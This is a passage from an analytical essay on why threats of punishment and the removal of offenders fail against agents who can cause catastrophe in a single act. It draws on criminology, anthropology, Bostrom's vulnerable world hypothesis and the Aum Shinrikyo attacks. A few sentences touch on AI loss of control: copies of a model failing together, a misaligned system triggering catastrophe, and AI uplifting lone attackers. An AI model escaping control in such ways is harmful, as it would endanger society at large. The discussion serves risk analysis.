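A company with just over $200 million, about a fiftieth of the $10 billion damage, would still find the $2 million precaution worth buying. The assets needed for the threat of liability to work also depend on the legal rule. Suppose that the only available precaution costs $1 million and halves the risk, to 0.5 per cent. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any accident it causes, the precaution saves it 0.5 per cent of its assets, so it needs $200 million for the precaution to be worth buying. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the full 1 per cent and $100 million is enough. Shavell shows that negligence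 rules generally have this advantage with injurers who cannot pay in full.

A judgment-proof party also takes on too many risky projects. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it would bear only a small part of those losses. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, they would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

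Governments can make insurance compulsory, and if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, it will charge the careless ones more. If it cannot, the insured may take even less care, because they no longer have their own assets at risk. Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. This excludes some operators who should be allowed to proceed, such as the owner of a chemical plant who could easily cover an expected loss of $100,000 but not a rare accident costing millions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds the same drawbacks in both remedies. Courts can pursue a parent company or an employer, and prosecutors can threaten prison, which may deter a director who has little money. These measures raise the upper limit of the threat, but insurers and parent companies can run out of money too. The remaining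 option is safety rules, which require the precaution whether or not the company would ever pay for an accident.

### When the threat has no force

In some cases the threat drops out of the offender's calculation altogether, however heavy the penalty is on paper:

- The agent expects to die in the act, as a suicide bomber does. A court could threaten nothing worse than what the bomber has already accepted.
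- The agent expects to get away with it. What counts is the agent's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, finds that people know the legal penalties only imperfectly, though they do respond to changes in enforcement.
- The agent does not value what the court would take. A fine means nothing to a hermit with no use for money.
- The agent expects that nobody will be left to punish it, like the passenger who sinks the boat.

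The threat of punishment would not stop the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

After the attacks of September 2001, many people in Washington thought that terrorists belonged on such a list. They argued that terrorists were irrational, or that they cared far more about their political ends than about anything a state could threaten. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* recounts that a 2002 report from RAND, an American research institute, called deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism.

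Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, replied that even if a threat cannot deter the most committed members of a terrorist network, it can often deter others. They argue that states could deter a group like the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed group in the Philippines with its own local aims, from helping al-Qaida, and might even coerce it into supplying intelligence on al-Qaida's operatives. *Global Counterterrorism* adds that terrorist organisations have rational leaders who must recruit, train, arm and pay their followers, and that they depend on outsiders for money and political support. The threat of punishment may therefore deter some of the people a suicide bomber relies on, such as a funder who wants to stay alive and out of prison.

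Police have used a similar approach against street gangs. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, they called gang members to meetings and warned them that if anyone in the gang committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against all of them, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Each member then had a reason to restrain the others. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 evaluations of such programmes, which usually combine threats with social services and help from the community. Overall, crime was 23 per cent lower than in comparison groups, and in the nine randomised trials it was 16 per cent lower. The largest reductions were in gang gun violence.

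Most dangerous people can be influenced, because they want something that others can give or withhold. But a programme that prevents a sixth of shootings is a success for a city because the city can survive the rest. The threat of punishment also works better when an attacker needs help, since a supplier, a banker or the owner of a safe house may refuse for fear of prison. That safeguard is missing when an attacker can act alone with materials already to hand.

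## Removing the offender: banishment, execution and prison

A 2014 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed that removing offenders, unlike threatening them, appears to require no assumptions about human behaviour. But it does require other people strong enough to seize the offender, and they usually can't tell whom to seize until someone has committed an offence.

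### Killing by common consent

Small societies without prisons have sometimes removed dangerous members by killing them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of 50 hunter-gatherer societies in *The moral consequences of social selection* (2014). All were of a kind that probably predominated in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Accounts of 24 of these societies mention capital punishment, usually for intimidating the group. Eleven societies reported killing people for malicious sorcery, five for repeated murder, three for other tyrannical behaviour and two for psychotic aggression. Only one reported an execution for theft, and only one for cheating over meat.

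The true number is probably higher, because the accounts are incomplete and cover only about a century. Boehm predicts that over ten thousand years every such society would have executed a bully. The sorcery cases show that a group can agree to kill someone and be wrong about the harm that person did.

In *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*, the anthropologist Richard Lee (2016) describes such killings among the Ju/'hoansi, whom older books call the !Kung. They had no chiefs, and one man told Lee that they were all headmen, each over himself. Through persistent questioning, Lee learned of 22 homicides between 1920 and 1955. Men fought with the poisoned arrows they used for hunting. Even with prompt treatment, a person hit by one had only a 50% chance of surviving. Fifteen of the deaths occurred in feuds, in which each killing gave someone a reason for the next.

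Execution was the last resort for ending a series of killings. In the 1940s a man named /Twi (the stroke stands for a click) had killed at least two people when the community ambushed him in daylight. According to Lee's list of cases, he killed another man and wounded a woman during the attack. As he lay dying, all the men shot him with poisoned arrows until, one informant said, "he looked like a porcupine". The women then joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Lee interprets this as a way of sharing responsibility for the death. Presumably it also left /Twi's relatives with no single killer to take revenge on.

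A man named Gau was harder to remove. He speared someone in the 1930s, and when the victim's side attacked him in retaliation, he killed one of them. In a second attack, Gau killed another man, and the attackers killed a man and a woman from his group but failed to kill him. Four people died in the two attacks. In the 1940s, a young man from outside the groups he was feuding with finally killed him in a sneak attack.

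These cases suggest that a coalition can remove an offender by force only if it is stronger than the offender and any allies, and can win with losses its members will accept. /Twi faced a united community, while Gau had a group of his own around him.

Boehm thinks that punishers in hunting bands usually lose very little by punishing, partly because hunters carry lethal weapons. With a poisoned arrow, a weak man can kill the strongest man in camp, but a cornered man can also kill one of the people who have come for him, as both /Twi and Gau did. The crowd can still win, because an archer shoots one person at a time and the others keep coming. If a single shot could kill all of them, their numbers would be no advantage.

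A state makes the coalition permanent and much stronger than almost any individual. Lee compares the killing of /Twi to a society briefly turning itself into a state. After a headman appointed by the neighbouring Tswana began to hear cases in the area in 1948, the Ju/'hoansi preferred to take serious conflicts to him. His court spared them from settling these conflicts themselves under the threat of retaliation.

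### Sending the offender away

A group that can overpower someone can banish them instead of killing them. In the fifth century BC, the citizens of Athens could expel a man for ten years through ostracism. Each year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, the citizens met about two months later, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery (an *ostrakon*) with the name of the man he most wanted gone. An ostracism required 6,000 votes, though ancient writers disagree about whether this meant votes in all or votes against one man. The man named most often had ten days to leave.

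Athenians could vote to exile a man for ten years without accusing him of a crime, and he had no chance to defend himself. They often used this procedure, called ostracism, against a politician they feared might make himself a tyrant, before he had tried to. He kept his property and citizenship, and could return afterward. The vote required a quorum, which ensured that a large coalition supported the decision, and the mild terms probably gave his friends less reason to fight it.

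Medieval courts used a harsher form of expulsion, outlawry, which removed the offender's legal protection. In England, a court could outlaw a man who repeatedly failed to answer a summons. He forfeited his goods, and early in the period anyone who met him could kill him, as they could a wolf. Iceland had no king and no police. Anyone could kill a full outlaw there, and nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him, while a lesser outlaw had to leave the island for three years. Outlawry suited weak governments because they did not have to catch or guard the offender. They relied on the whole population to enforce the sentence, so an outlaw with friends to help him or a large forest to hide in could go on robbing travellers.

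Banishment assumes that an exile can do little harm from outside to the people who banished him. If a village drives out a thief, he can no longer steal from its houses, though he may steal from the next village. But if he settles upstream, he can still foul the first village's water. The Athenian general Themistocles defeated the Persian fleet at Salamis in 480 BC, and about a decade later the Athenians ostracised him. He later entered the service of the Persian king, who made him governor of a city in Asia Minor. Few people knew more about how to fight the Athenian navy, though he does not seem to have harmed Athens from there.

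The passengers on the small boat could not banish the man with the hammer without killing him, because they had nowhere to send him but the sea.

### What a prison sentence prevents

A prison gives the state somewhere to send offenders while keeping them under guard. Some still commit crimes inside, but they have far fewer opportunities. Researchers have tried to estimate how many offences this prevents, using a model that Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar published in 1973. Let λ (lambda) be the number of offences a person commits in a year of freedom, and T the number of years in prison. In its simplest form, the model multiplies the two. With two corrections that later researchers have stressed, it becomes

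offences prevented = λ × T − R − D

R is the number of offences committed by people who take the prisoner's place, and D is the number the prisoner would have stopped committing with age anyway.

Suppose someone who commits 10 offences a year receives a five-year sentence. The first term is 10 × 5 = 50. If their offending would have fallen by a fifth each year, they would have committed 10 offences in the first year, 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third, and about 34 over the five years, so D is about 16. If replacements commit a quarter of those 34 offences, R is about 8. The sentence therefore prevents about 25 offences rather than 50.

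Doubling the sentence to ten years would add much less than the first five years did. At the same rate of decline, the offender would have committed about 11 offences in the second five years, and the extra time would prevent about 8 of them after allowing for replacement. Real offending also declines with age. The National Academies report that property crime peaks in the mid-teens and violent crime in the late teens, and both then fall rapidly. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024) names ageing and replacement as two reasons long sentences aimed at the most active offenders have achieved less than their supporters hoped.

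Replacement matters most in illegal markets. The National Academies describe a street corner in Milwaukee where police made 94 drug arrests in three months in the mid-1990s. The cases were easy to prosecute, but the drug market continued to thrive because other dealers could serve the customers of those arrested. Imprisoning a violent husband creates no such opening for someone else. Accomplices also make it harder to estimate how much crime imprisonment prevents, since two burglars may carry on without the third. Ignoring accomplices can inflate an estimate by more than a third. When Marvell and Moody corrected one set of estimates for accomplices and several other factors, the estimated effect of imprisonment fell by 77 per cent.

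Early studies asked prisoners how many crimes they had committed before their arrest, and estimated from the answers that each year of imprisonment prevented almost 200 felonies. In *Incapacitation*, the criminologist Shawn Bushway explains that this figure was too high because a few extremely active prisoners had pulled up the average, and because the questions covered what was probably the busiest period of each prisoner's criminal career. He puts the best modern estimates at two to five serious crimes prevented for each year of imprisonment.

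Some of these estimates come from sudden changes in the number of prisoners, which show the effect on total crime, including any crimes by people who replace imprisoned offenders. When American courts ordered overcrowded prisons to hold fewer people, and when Italy released prisoners under collective pardons, the results implied that a year in prison had prevented 15 to 20 felonies. After California reduced its prison population in 2011, the estimate was only about a tenth as large, though imprecise. Such studies cannot fully separate incapacitation from deterrence, because a mass release also makes prison seem less likely to everyone else.

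### A few people, many offences

The estimates vary so much partly because offenders commit crimes at very different rates. In a survey of 2,190 prisoners in three US states in the 1970s, the typical California prisoner who admitted to robbery had committed about 5 robberies a year, but the average was 42, and the most active tenth had each committed more than 107. Five years in prison would prevent about 212 robberies by someone who offended at the average rate, but only about 26 by the typical robber, even before correcting for age and replacement.

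Researchers have found the same concentration by following everybody born in a particular year. *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy, 1982) covers 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from the age of 10 to 18. Police recorded 10,214 offences by 3,475 of them, or 35 per cent. Nearly half of these 3,475 boys had only one offence, but 627 boys, about 6 per cent of the whole group, had at least five each and accounted for 52 per cent of the offences. These 627 boys also accounted for 71 per cent of the homicides and 82 per cent of the robberies, according to *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1984). Among boys born in 1958, 7.5 per cent committed 61 per cent of the offences.

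These figures count contacts with the police, so they partly reflect whom the police chose to stop. Convictions are a stricter measure, and they are concentrated too. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) followed almost 2.4 million people born between 1958 and 1980 through Swedish registers. By the end of 2004, 3.9 per cent of them had at least one conviction for a violent crime. The 1 per cent with three or more had 63 per cent of all violent convictions. The chance of another conviction rose with each one, from 44 per cent after the first to 68 per cent after the third.

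This concentration makes removal effective. If every Swede had committed the same small number of violent crimes, locking up any one of them would have made almost no difference. Because a few people commit so many of the crimes, a society can prevent a good deal of crime by removing those few, and their past offences help to identify them.

People who offend more often are more likely to be caught, so prisons fill up with the most active offenders even if the police make no special effort to find them. The National Academies cite an estimate that prisoners had offended at 10 to 50 times the rate of offenders who were still free. As the prison population grows, the people added are therefore less active offenders, and imprisoning each of them prevents fewer crimes.

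A Dutch law aimed at habitual offenders came close to the ideal case for removing offenders. It allowed courts to impose two-year prison sentences on people with at least ten previous convictions, who might otherwise have served two months. Those sentenced had an average of 31 convictions, nearly all for minor property crimes. Bushway reports an estimate that each year of imprisonment under this law prevented more than 50 recorded crimes. The effect shrank as courts applied the law to people with shorter records.

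### The offences that come before removal

Even a perfect prison can hold offenders only after the authorities have identified them. If each offence carries a 5 per cent chance of imprisonment, an offender will commit an average of 20 offences for each prison term, including the one that leads to it. At 10 offences a year, that takes two years. With a five-year sentence, the offender spends five of every seven years in prison and commits about 71 per cent fewer offences than they would if never imprisoned. This ignores the effects of ageing and of other offenders taking their place. The reduction would be a good result for burglary, but only because victims can bear the 20 burglaries that come first.

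The Swedish figures give an upper limit on how much violent crime Sweden could have prevented by permanently removing everyone who reached a certain number of violent convictions, assuming nobody replaced them.

| Removal after | People removed | Share of all violent convictions prevented | Share of those removed who had no later violent conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st conviction | 93,642 | 60% | 56% |
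| 2nd conviction | 41,257 | 42% | 41% |
| 3rd conviction | 24,342 | 32% | 32% |
| 5th conviction | 11,696 | 20% | 25% |
| 11th conviction | 2,812 | 7% | 17% |

Falk and colleagues give a higher figure, 53 per cent, for stopping offenders after a third conviction. But this counts every conviction of people who had four or more, including their first three, which removal after the third could not have prevented. Counting only the later convictions gives 32 per cent.

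Removing people sooner prevents more crime, but it also removes more people who would not have offended again. More than half of those who would be removed after a first conviction had no second one, although some of them may have been serving long sentences for the first. Even removing everyone at that point would not prevent the 40 per cent of the convictions that were first convictions. *We can't incarcerate our way out of crime*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, similarly argues that if the United States imprisoned all of the roughly five million people it arrests in a year, new offenders would still start the next year.

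The incapacitation formula counts offences, which is reasonable when they do similar amounts of harm. To see what removal is worth when they do not, we can add up the harm instead. Let h₁ be the harm from an offender's first offence, h₂ the harm from the second, and so on. If the offence that exposes the offender is number k, then removal can prevent at most

hₖ₊₁ + hₖ₊₂ + hₖ₊₃ + …

Suppose a person commits 10 offences a year, each doing $1,000 of harm, and the police catch them after the first. A five-year sentence then prevents up to 50 more offences and $50,000 of harm, but it can't undo the first $1,000. If the first offence instead does $10 billion of harm and the later ones would still have done $1,000 each, the sentence still prevents at most $50,000 of harm, because it begins after the first offence.

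Removal therefore depends on harm being concentrated in a few people who each commit many separate harmful acts. Harm done by one person in a single act is even more concentrated, but removing that person afterwards prevents none of it. A society that survives a catastrophe may still have good reason to remove whoever caused it, since they might be able to cause another.

An offender may commit lesser crimes before a first catastrophic act. *Offending Trajectories in Violent Offenders* cites a review which concluded that non-violent crimes usually precede violent ones. Someone planning a mass poisoning might steal the chemicals first, or fail at the first attempt, and a prison sentence for either could prevent the poisoning. This protects against people who are impulsive or need several tries. It is a weaker safeguard against someone patient enough to keep a clean record until the catastrophic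 act, like a cashier who waits forty years to steal a large enough sum. It also fails when a single lawful-looking step can cause the harm.

Confinement also works because a person has only one body, whereas deleting one copy of an AI model would leave any other copies intact. Removal can prevent a first offence only by detaining people who have done nothing yet. Falk and colleagues note that first violent offences are particularly hard to predict, largely because they are rare. Of the people in their registers, 96 per cent never had a violent conviction.

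## What changes when one act can be catastrophic

A city can have thousands of burglaries a year and still be a decent place to live, so its police and courts do their job if they keep the number down. When one act could ruin the whole society, the number of offences matters much less than the chance that anyone ever commits one.

### The chance of at least one

Suppose that N people could each cause a catastrophe, that each has a chance q of doing so in any given year, and that they act independently. The chance that one particular person does nothing is 1 − q, and the chance that all of them do nothing is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore

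1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If 10,000 people can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 per cent a year and about 63 per cent over a century. To keep the risk for the whole century near 1 per cent, each person's yearly chance would have to be about one in a hundred million.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the same 10,000 people commit a theft each year, and that each theft costs $1,000. Each person is then ten thousand times as likely to commit a theft as they were to cause a catastrophe in the first example. At least one theft a year is practically certain, but the total annual loss is about $100,000, or $10 per person, which the group could bear indefinitely.

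*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization might last once many of its members could end it. The risk reaches 50 per cent after roughly 0.7 / (N × q) years, which is 70 years for the 10,000 people above. To gauge how large N might become, Sotos, a physician, counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. Very few of these people could engineer a dangerous organism today, but Sotos thinks a few new inventions could quickly put 10,000 people in a position to end civilization. Even if each had only a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a year, the risk would reach 1 per cent within about ten years. He also imagines a million hospital workers who routinely design viruses to treat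 cancer. To keep the risk equally low, each worker's yearly chance would have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature makes impossible. His estimates cover accidents and stupidity as well as malice.

These results depend on a guess for q, which nobody has measured for acts of this kind. The formula also treats each person's chance of causing a catastrophe as independent from one year to the next. Suppose instead that one person in a million would cause a catastrophe at the first opportunity and that nobody else ever would. Then 10,000 people who kept the power for a century would pose a total risk of about 1 per cent, not 63 per cent. The higher figure fits better if people change, if new people keep acquiring the power, or if the catastrophe could be an accident. Agents are also not always independent of each other, since copies of one AI model might go wrong together.

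### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents a thought experiment about "easy nukes", in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the US government had closed every physics department, the physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous about their subject, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. The police could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but not every piece of broken glass in the countryside. Before long some people would have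 blown up cities out of hatred or for ransom, and others just to see what would happen. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon their cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids.

It was not obvious beforehand that bombs would be so hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

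Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly how the world is now, and it has three features:

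- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most pursue money, status, comfort and the like, but a few belong to the apocalyptic residual and would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

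Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

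Bostrom would call easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to make civilization vulnerable. If anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would be vulnerable even if each bomb destroyed only one city. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a small bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

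Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Suppose that one person in a thousand felt tempted to destroy a city, and that the threat of punishment dissuaded 99.9 per cent of them. That would be an astonishing success by the standards of ordinary crime, but it would still leave 8,000 people. Bostrom therefore argues that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator. Certain capture would not increase the maximum punishment a court can impose.

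The figure of one in a million is a guess, and Bostrom offers no data for it. He argues that the exact number matters less than one might expect. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with some future technology would take one willing person or thousands. If there are 8,000 willing people, cutting their number to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000.

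Halving helps much more when few of those who have the power are willing to use it. In the example with 10,000 people, halving each person's yearly chance lowers the risk over a century from 63 to 39 per cent. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology might at first require special equipment, so only the staff of certain laboratories could use it for a few years. Careful screening of those staff could then make a real difference. Once everybody can use the technology, he sees no general protection without preventive policing so extensive that it would require near-universal surveillance.

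### A cult that wanted the apocalypse

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Later accounts give 14 deaths.

The sect Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert, then taught that only they would survive it, and finally decided that they should cause it. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology.

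That programme failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how members drove trucks past two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying a liquid they believed contained botulinum toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Later attempts to spread anthrax may have killed some birds and pets, but apparently harmed no people. Bleek's account draws on CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row.

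Aum is the clearest known case of people who belonged to the apocalyptic residual but lacked catastrophic reach. Its members do not count towards N in the formula, because N includes only those who could succeed. Bleek finds grounds for "both comfort and concern" in the failure. Biological weapons proved harder to make than people often assume, even for a rich group with some training. But the cult was also careless and easily distracted, and a later group might not be. We can't estimate from a single case how often such groups will arise.

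The authorities also had several chances to stop the cult. In 1989 its members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. These murders came before the cult first attempted a biological attack, so arrests for them could have stopped it even if its first weapon had worked. In autumn 1990 the police detained three leaders for a lesser crime, a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it did not revive the biological programme until 1992. Bleek thinks that the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened the group, and that responding firmly to such crimes may make worse ones less likely.

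### Losing the chance to learn

Societies have usually improved their sanctions by trying them and learning what went wrong from the offences people still committed. Researchers could test police patrols in Minneapolis because many street corners there had a lot of crime. California's legislators could have learned from the violent crimes that followed their three-strikes law.

This approach cannot work for existential risks, as Bostrom argued in 2002. People must instead foresee new kinds of threat and accept the expense and moral drawbacks of acting before a disaster. Both are difficult. People have no past disasters of the same kind to learn from, and they may not much fear something that has never happened. Protection that one country pays for also benefits all the others, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

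Two calculations by nuclear weapons scientists show the difference between a mistake people can correct afterward and one they would not survive. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the whole planet. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. If they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to correct the error. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists learned from the test that they had been wrong to assume one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

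A century without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low, whereas a police chief can tell within months whether burglaries have fallen. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, a society would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century unharmed. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 years to be equally confident that the risk over a century was below 1 per cent.

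Nielsen thinks the fact that nature has never produced an easy way to destroy everything is weak evidence that none exists, though some people find it reassuring. In billions of years, chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands how matter works can search directly for the dangerous ones.

Only terminal harm takes away every chance to learn. After an event that just reached Bostrom's threshold, 85 per cent of humanity would still be alive, and some countries could probably still change their laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about AI. Research on accidents and infrastructure shows that a local failure can spread, but the much stronger claim that humanity could never recover needs its own evidence. Anyone arguing from irreversibility has to show how the damage would start and spread,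 and also what would make recovery impossible.

### How many people would do it

Very few people seem to want to destroy civilization. Most terrorists have narrower goals, such as territory, a government or revenge on a particular enemy, and would gain nothing by destroying the whole world. Those who do want to destroy everything may also be bad at it. A delusional or impulsive person will struggle to finish a long technical project, and one who hates everybody will struggle to find helpers.

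If that is right, few people have both the motive and the ability to cause a catastrophe, so few agents meet the description in premise 3. The objection does not show that sanctions would restrain those who do, and it depends on the skills staying scarce. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will make those skills common. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that disturbed, unskilled individuals may have the most to gain from AI's help. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, he predicts that AI will raise the "disturbed loner" to the level of a virologist with a PhD.

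Suppose 10,000 specialists each have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance is so low because people who spend ten years learning to cure diseases rarely want to spread them. The total risk is then about 1 per cent over a century. If a new tool gave the same ability to a million other people, each with a one-in-a-million annual chance of misusing it, the risk would rise to about 63 per cent in a single year. The numbers are invented, but they show why the competence of today's would-be mass murderers is a poor guide to the risk once help is easy to get.

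In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson noted that many people in the technology industry thought it was becoming easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He doubted this and said he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone today can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader replied that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay to develop it.

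If Hanson is right, hardly any individual can cause a catastrophe on the scale of a civilization, and perhaps none ever will be able to. The argument would then be valid but apply to few cases, if any. Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the more hopeful view that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization almost inevitable, even if they govern themselves no better than they do now. He considers it an open question whether cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" exist.

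A flat trend is good evidence about weapons people have already built, but it can't rule out one surprising invention. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in grains of magnesium, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one, and a chart of past fires would not show the danger. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight.

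Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad law. More government might prevent one unlikely catastrophe but cause a different unlikely one, and it is very hard to weigh the two risks. This is an objection to premise 4, that others must stop such an agent before it acts. Even if sanctions would fail, prevention could be the worse choice if the threat is unlikely enough and the preventive measures are dangerous enough.

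The size of the apocalyptic residual may also depend on how societies treat people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance makes a society more totalitarian and so creates more people who want to destroy it.

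Ćirković's main example is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many people such regimes radicalise. But the mechanism is believable, and if it is real, prevention could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. It also suggests another response, which premise 4 leaves out: giving fewer people a reason to want to commit the act. This would help most while few people are able to carry it out. In a world of easy nukes, deradicalising half of the residual would still leave thousands. Ćirković accepts that the number may never reach zero, and hopes mainly to buy time.

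### Defences and early warnings

Whether one agent can cause a catastrophe depends on how well a society can withstand an attack, so better defences can remove that ability. Vaccines, air filters or a larger food reserve might let a civilization survive an attack that would otherwise have ended it. Bostrom describes periods of vulnerability that begin when somebody discovers a dangerous technology and end when an affordable protection becomes available.

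The chance of an eventual catastrophe depends on whether the yearly risk falls over time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year makes a catastrophe almost certain in the long run. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total risk is only about 18 per cent, however long the society lasts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that if society becomes vulnerable to losing control of AI, we should assume that a misaligned system or a malfunction will eventually trigger the loss, because nobody could prove beforehand that nothing would. That may be a sensible precaution, but it does not follow from the arithmetic unless the vulnerability lasts.

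Sotos gives several reasons why the danger might last, at least in biology. A defence against one pathogen may do nothing against the next. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the danger could continue for a million years. People also have to make a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the disease takes hold, and some government has to decide in time to use it. Defenders won't necessarily lose, but these difficulties suggest that they need their defences in place before the first attack, which is itself a form of prevention.

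The harm one agent can do may also grow gradually. The first people to misuse a new technology might kill hundreds, and later ones thousands, before anyone could kill millions. Society would then survive the early offences and could tighten its rules after each one, much as the Ju/'hoansi moved from jokes to harsh words. This challenges the assumption that no smaller offence, by the same agent or another, will come before the catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that such warnings would change politics. He thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

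But people do not always act on a warning. In 1993, when Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the group's attack on the Tokyo underground two years later. For decades during the Cold War, both superpowers understood that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they agreed to only limited disarmament. Bostrom also points out that if a laboratory published a dangerous result and somebody online explained how to misuse it, governments might have only hours or days to respond.

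Premise 4 is too strong where small disasters come first and people act on them, because a society can then still learn by trial and error. It is much more convincing when the agent can wait. Each of Aum's failed attempts gave the police another chance to notice. A more patient group could have practised in private and made its first public attempt only once it expected to succeed.

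## What AI systems can reach, and why removing one copy is not enough

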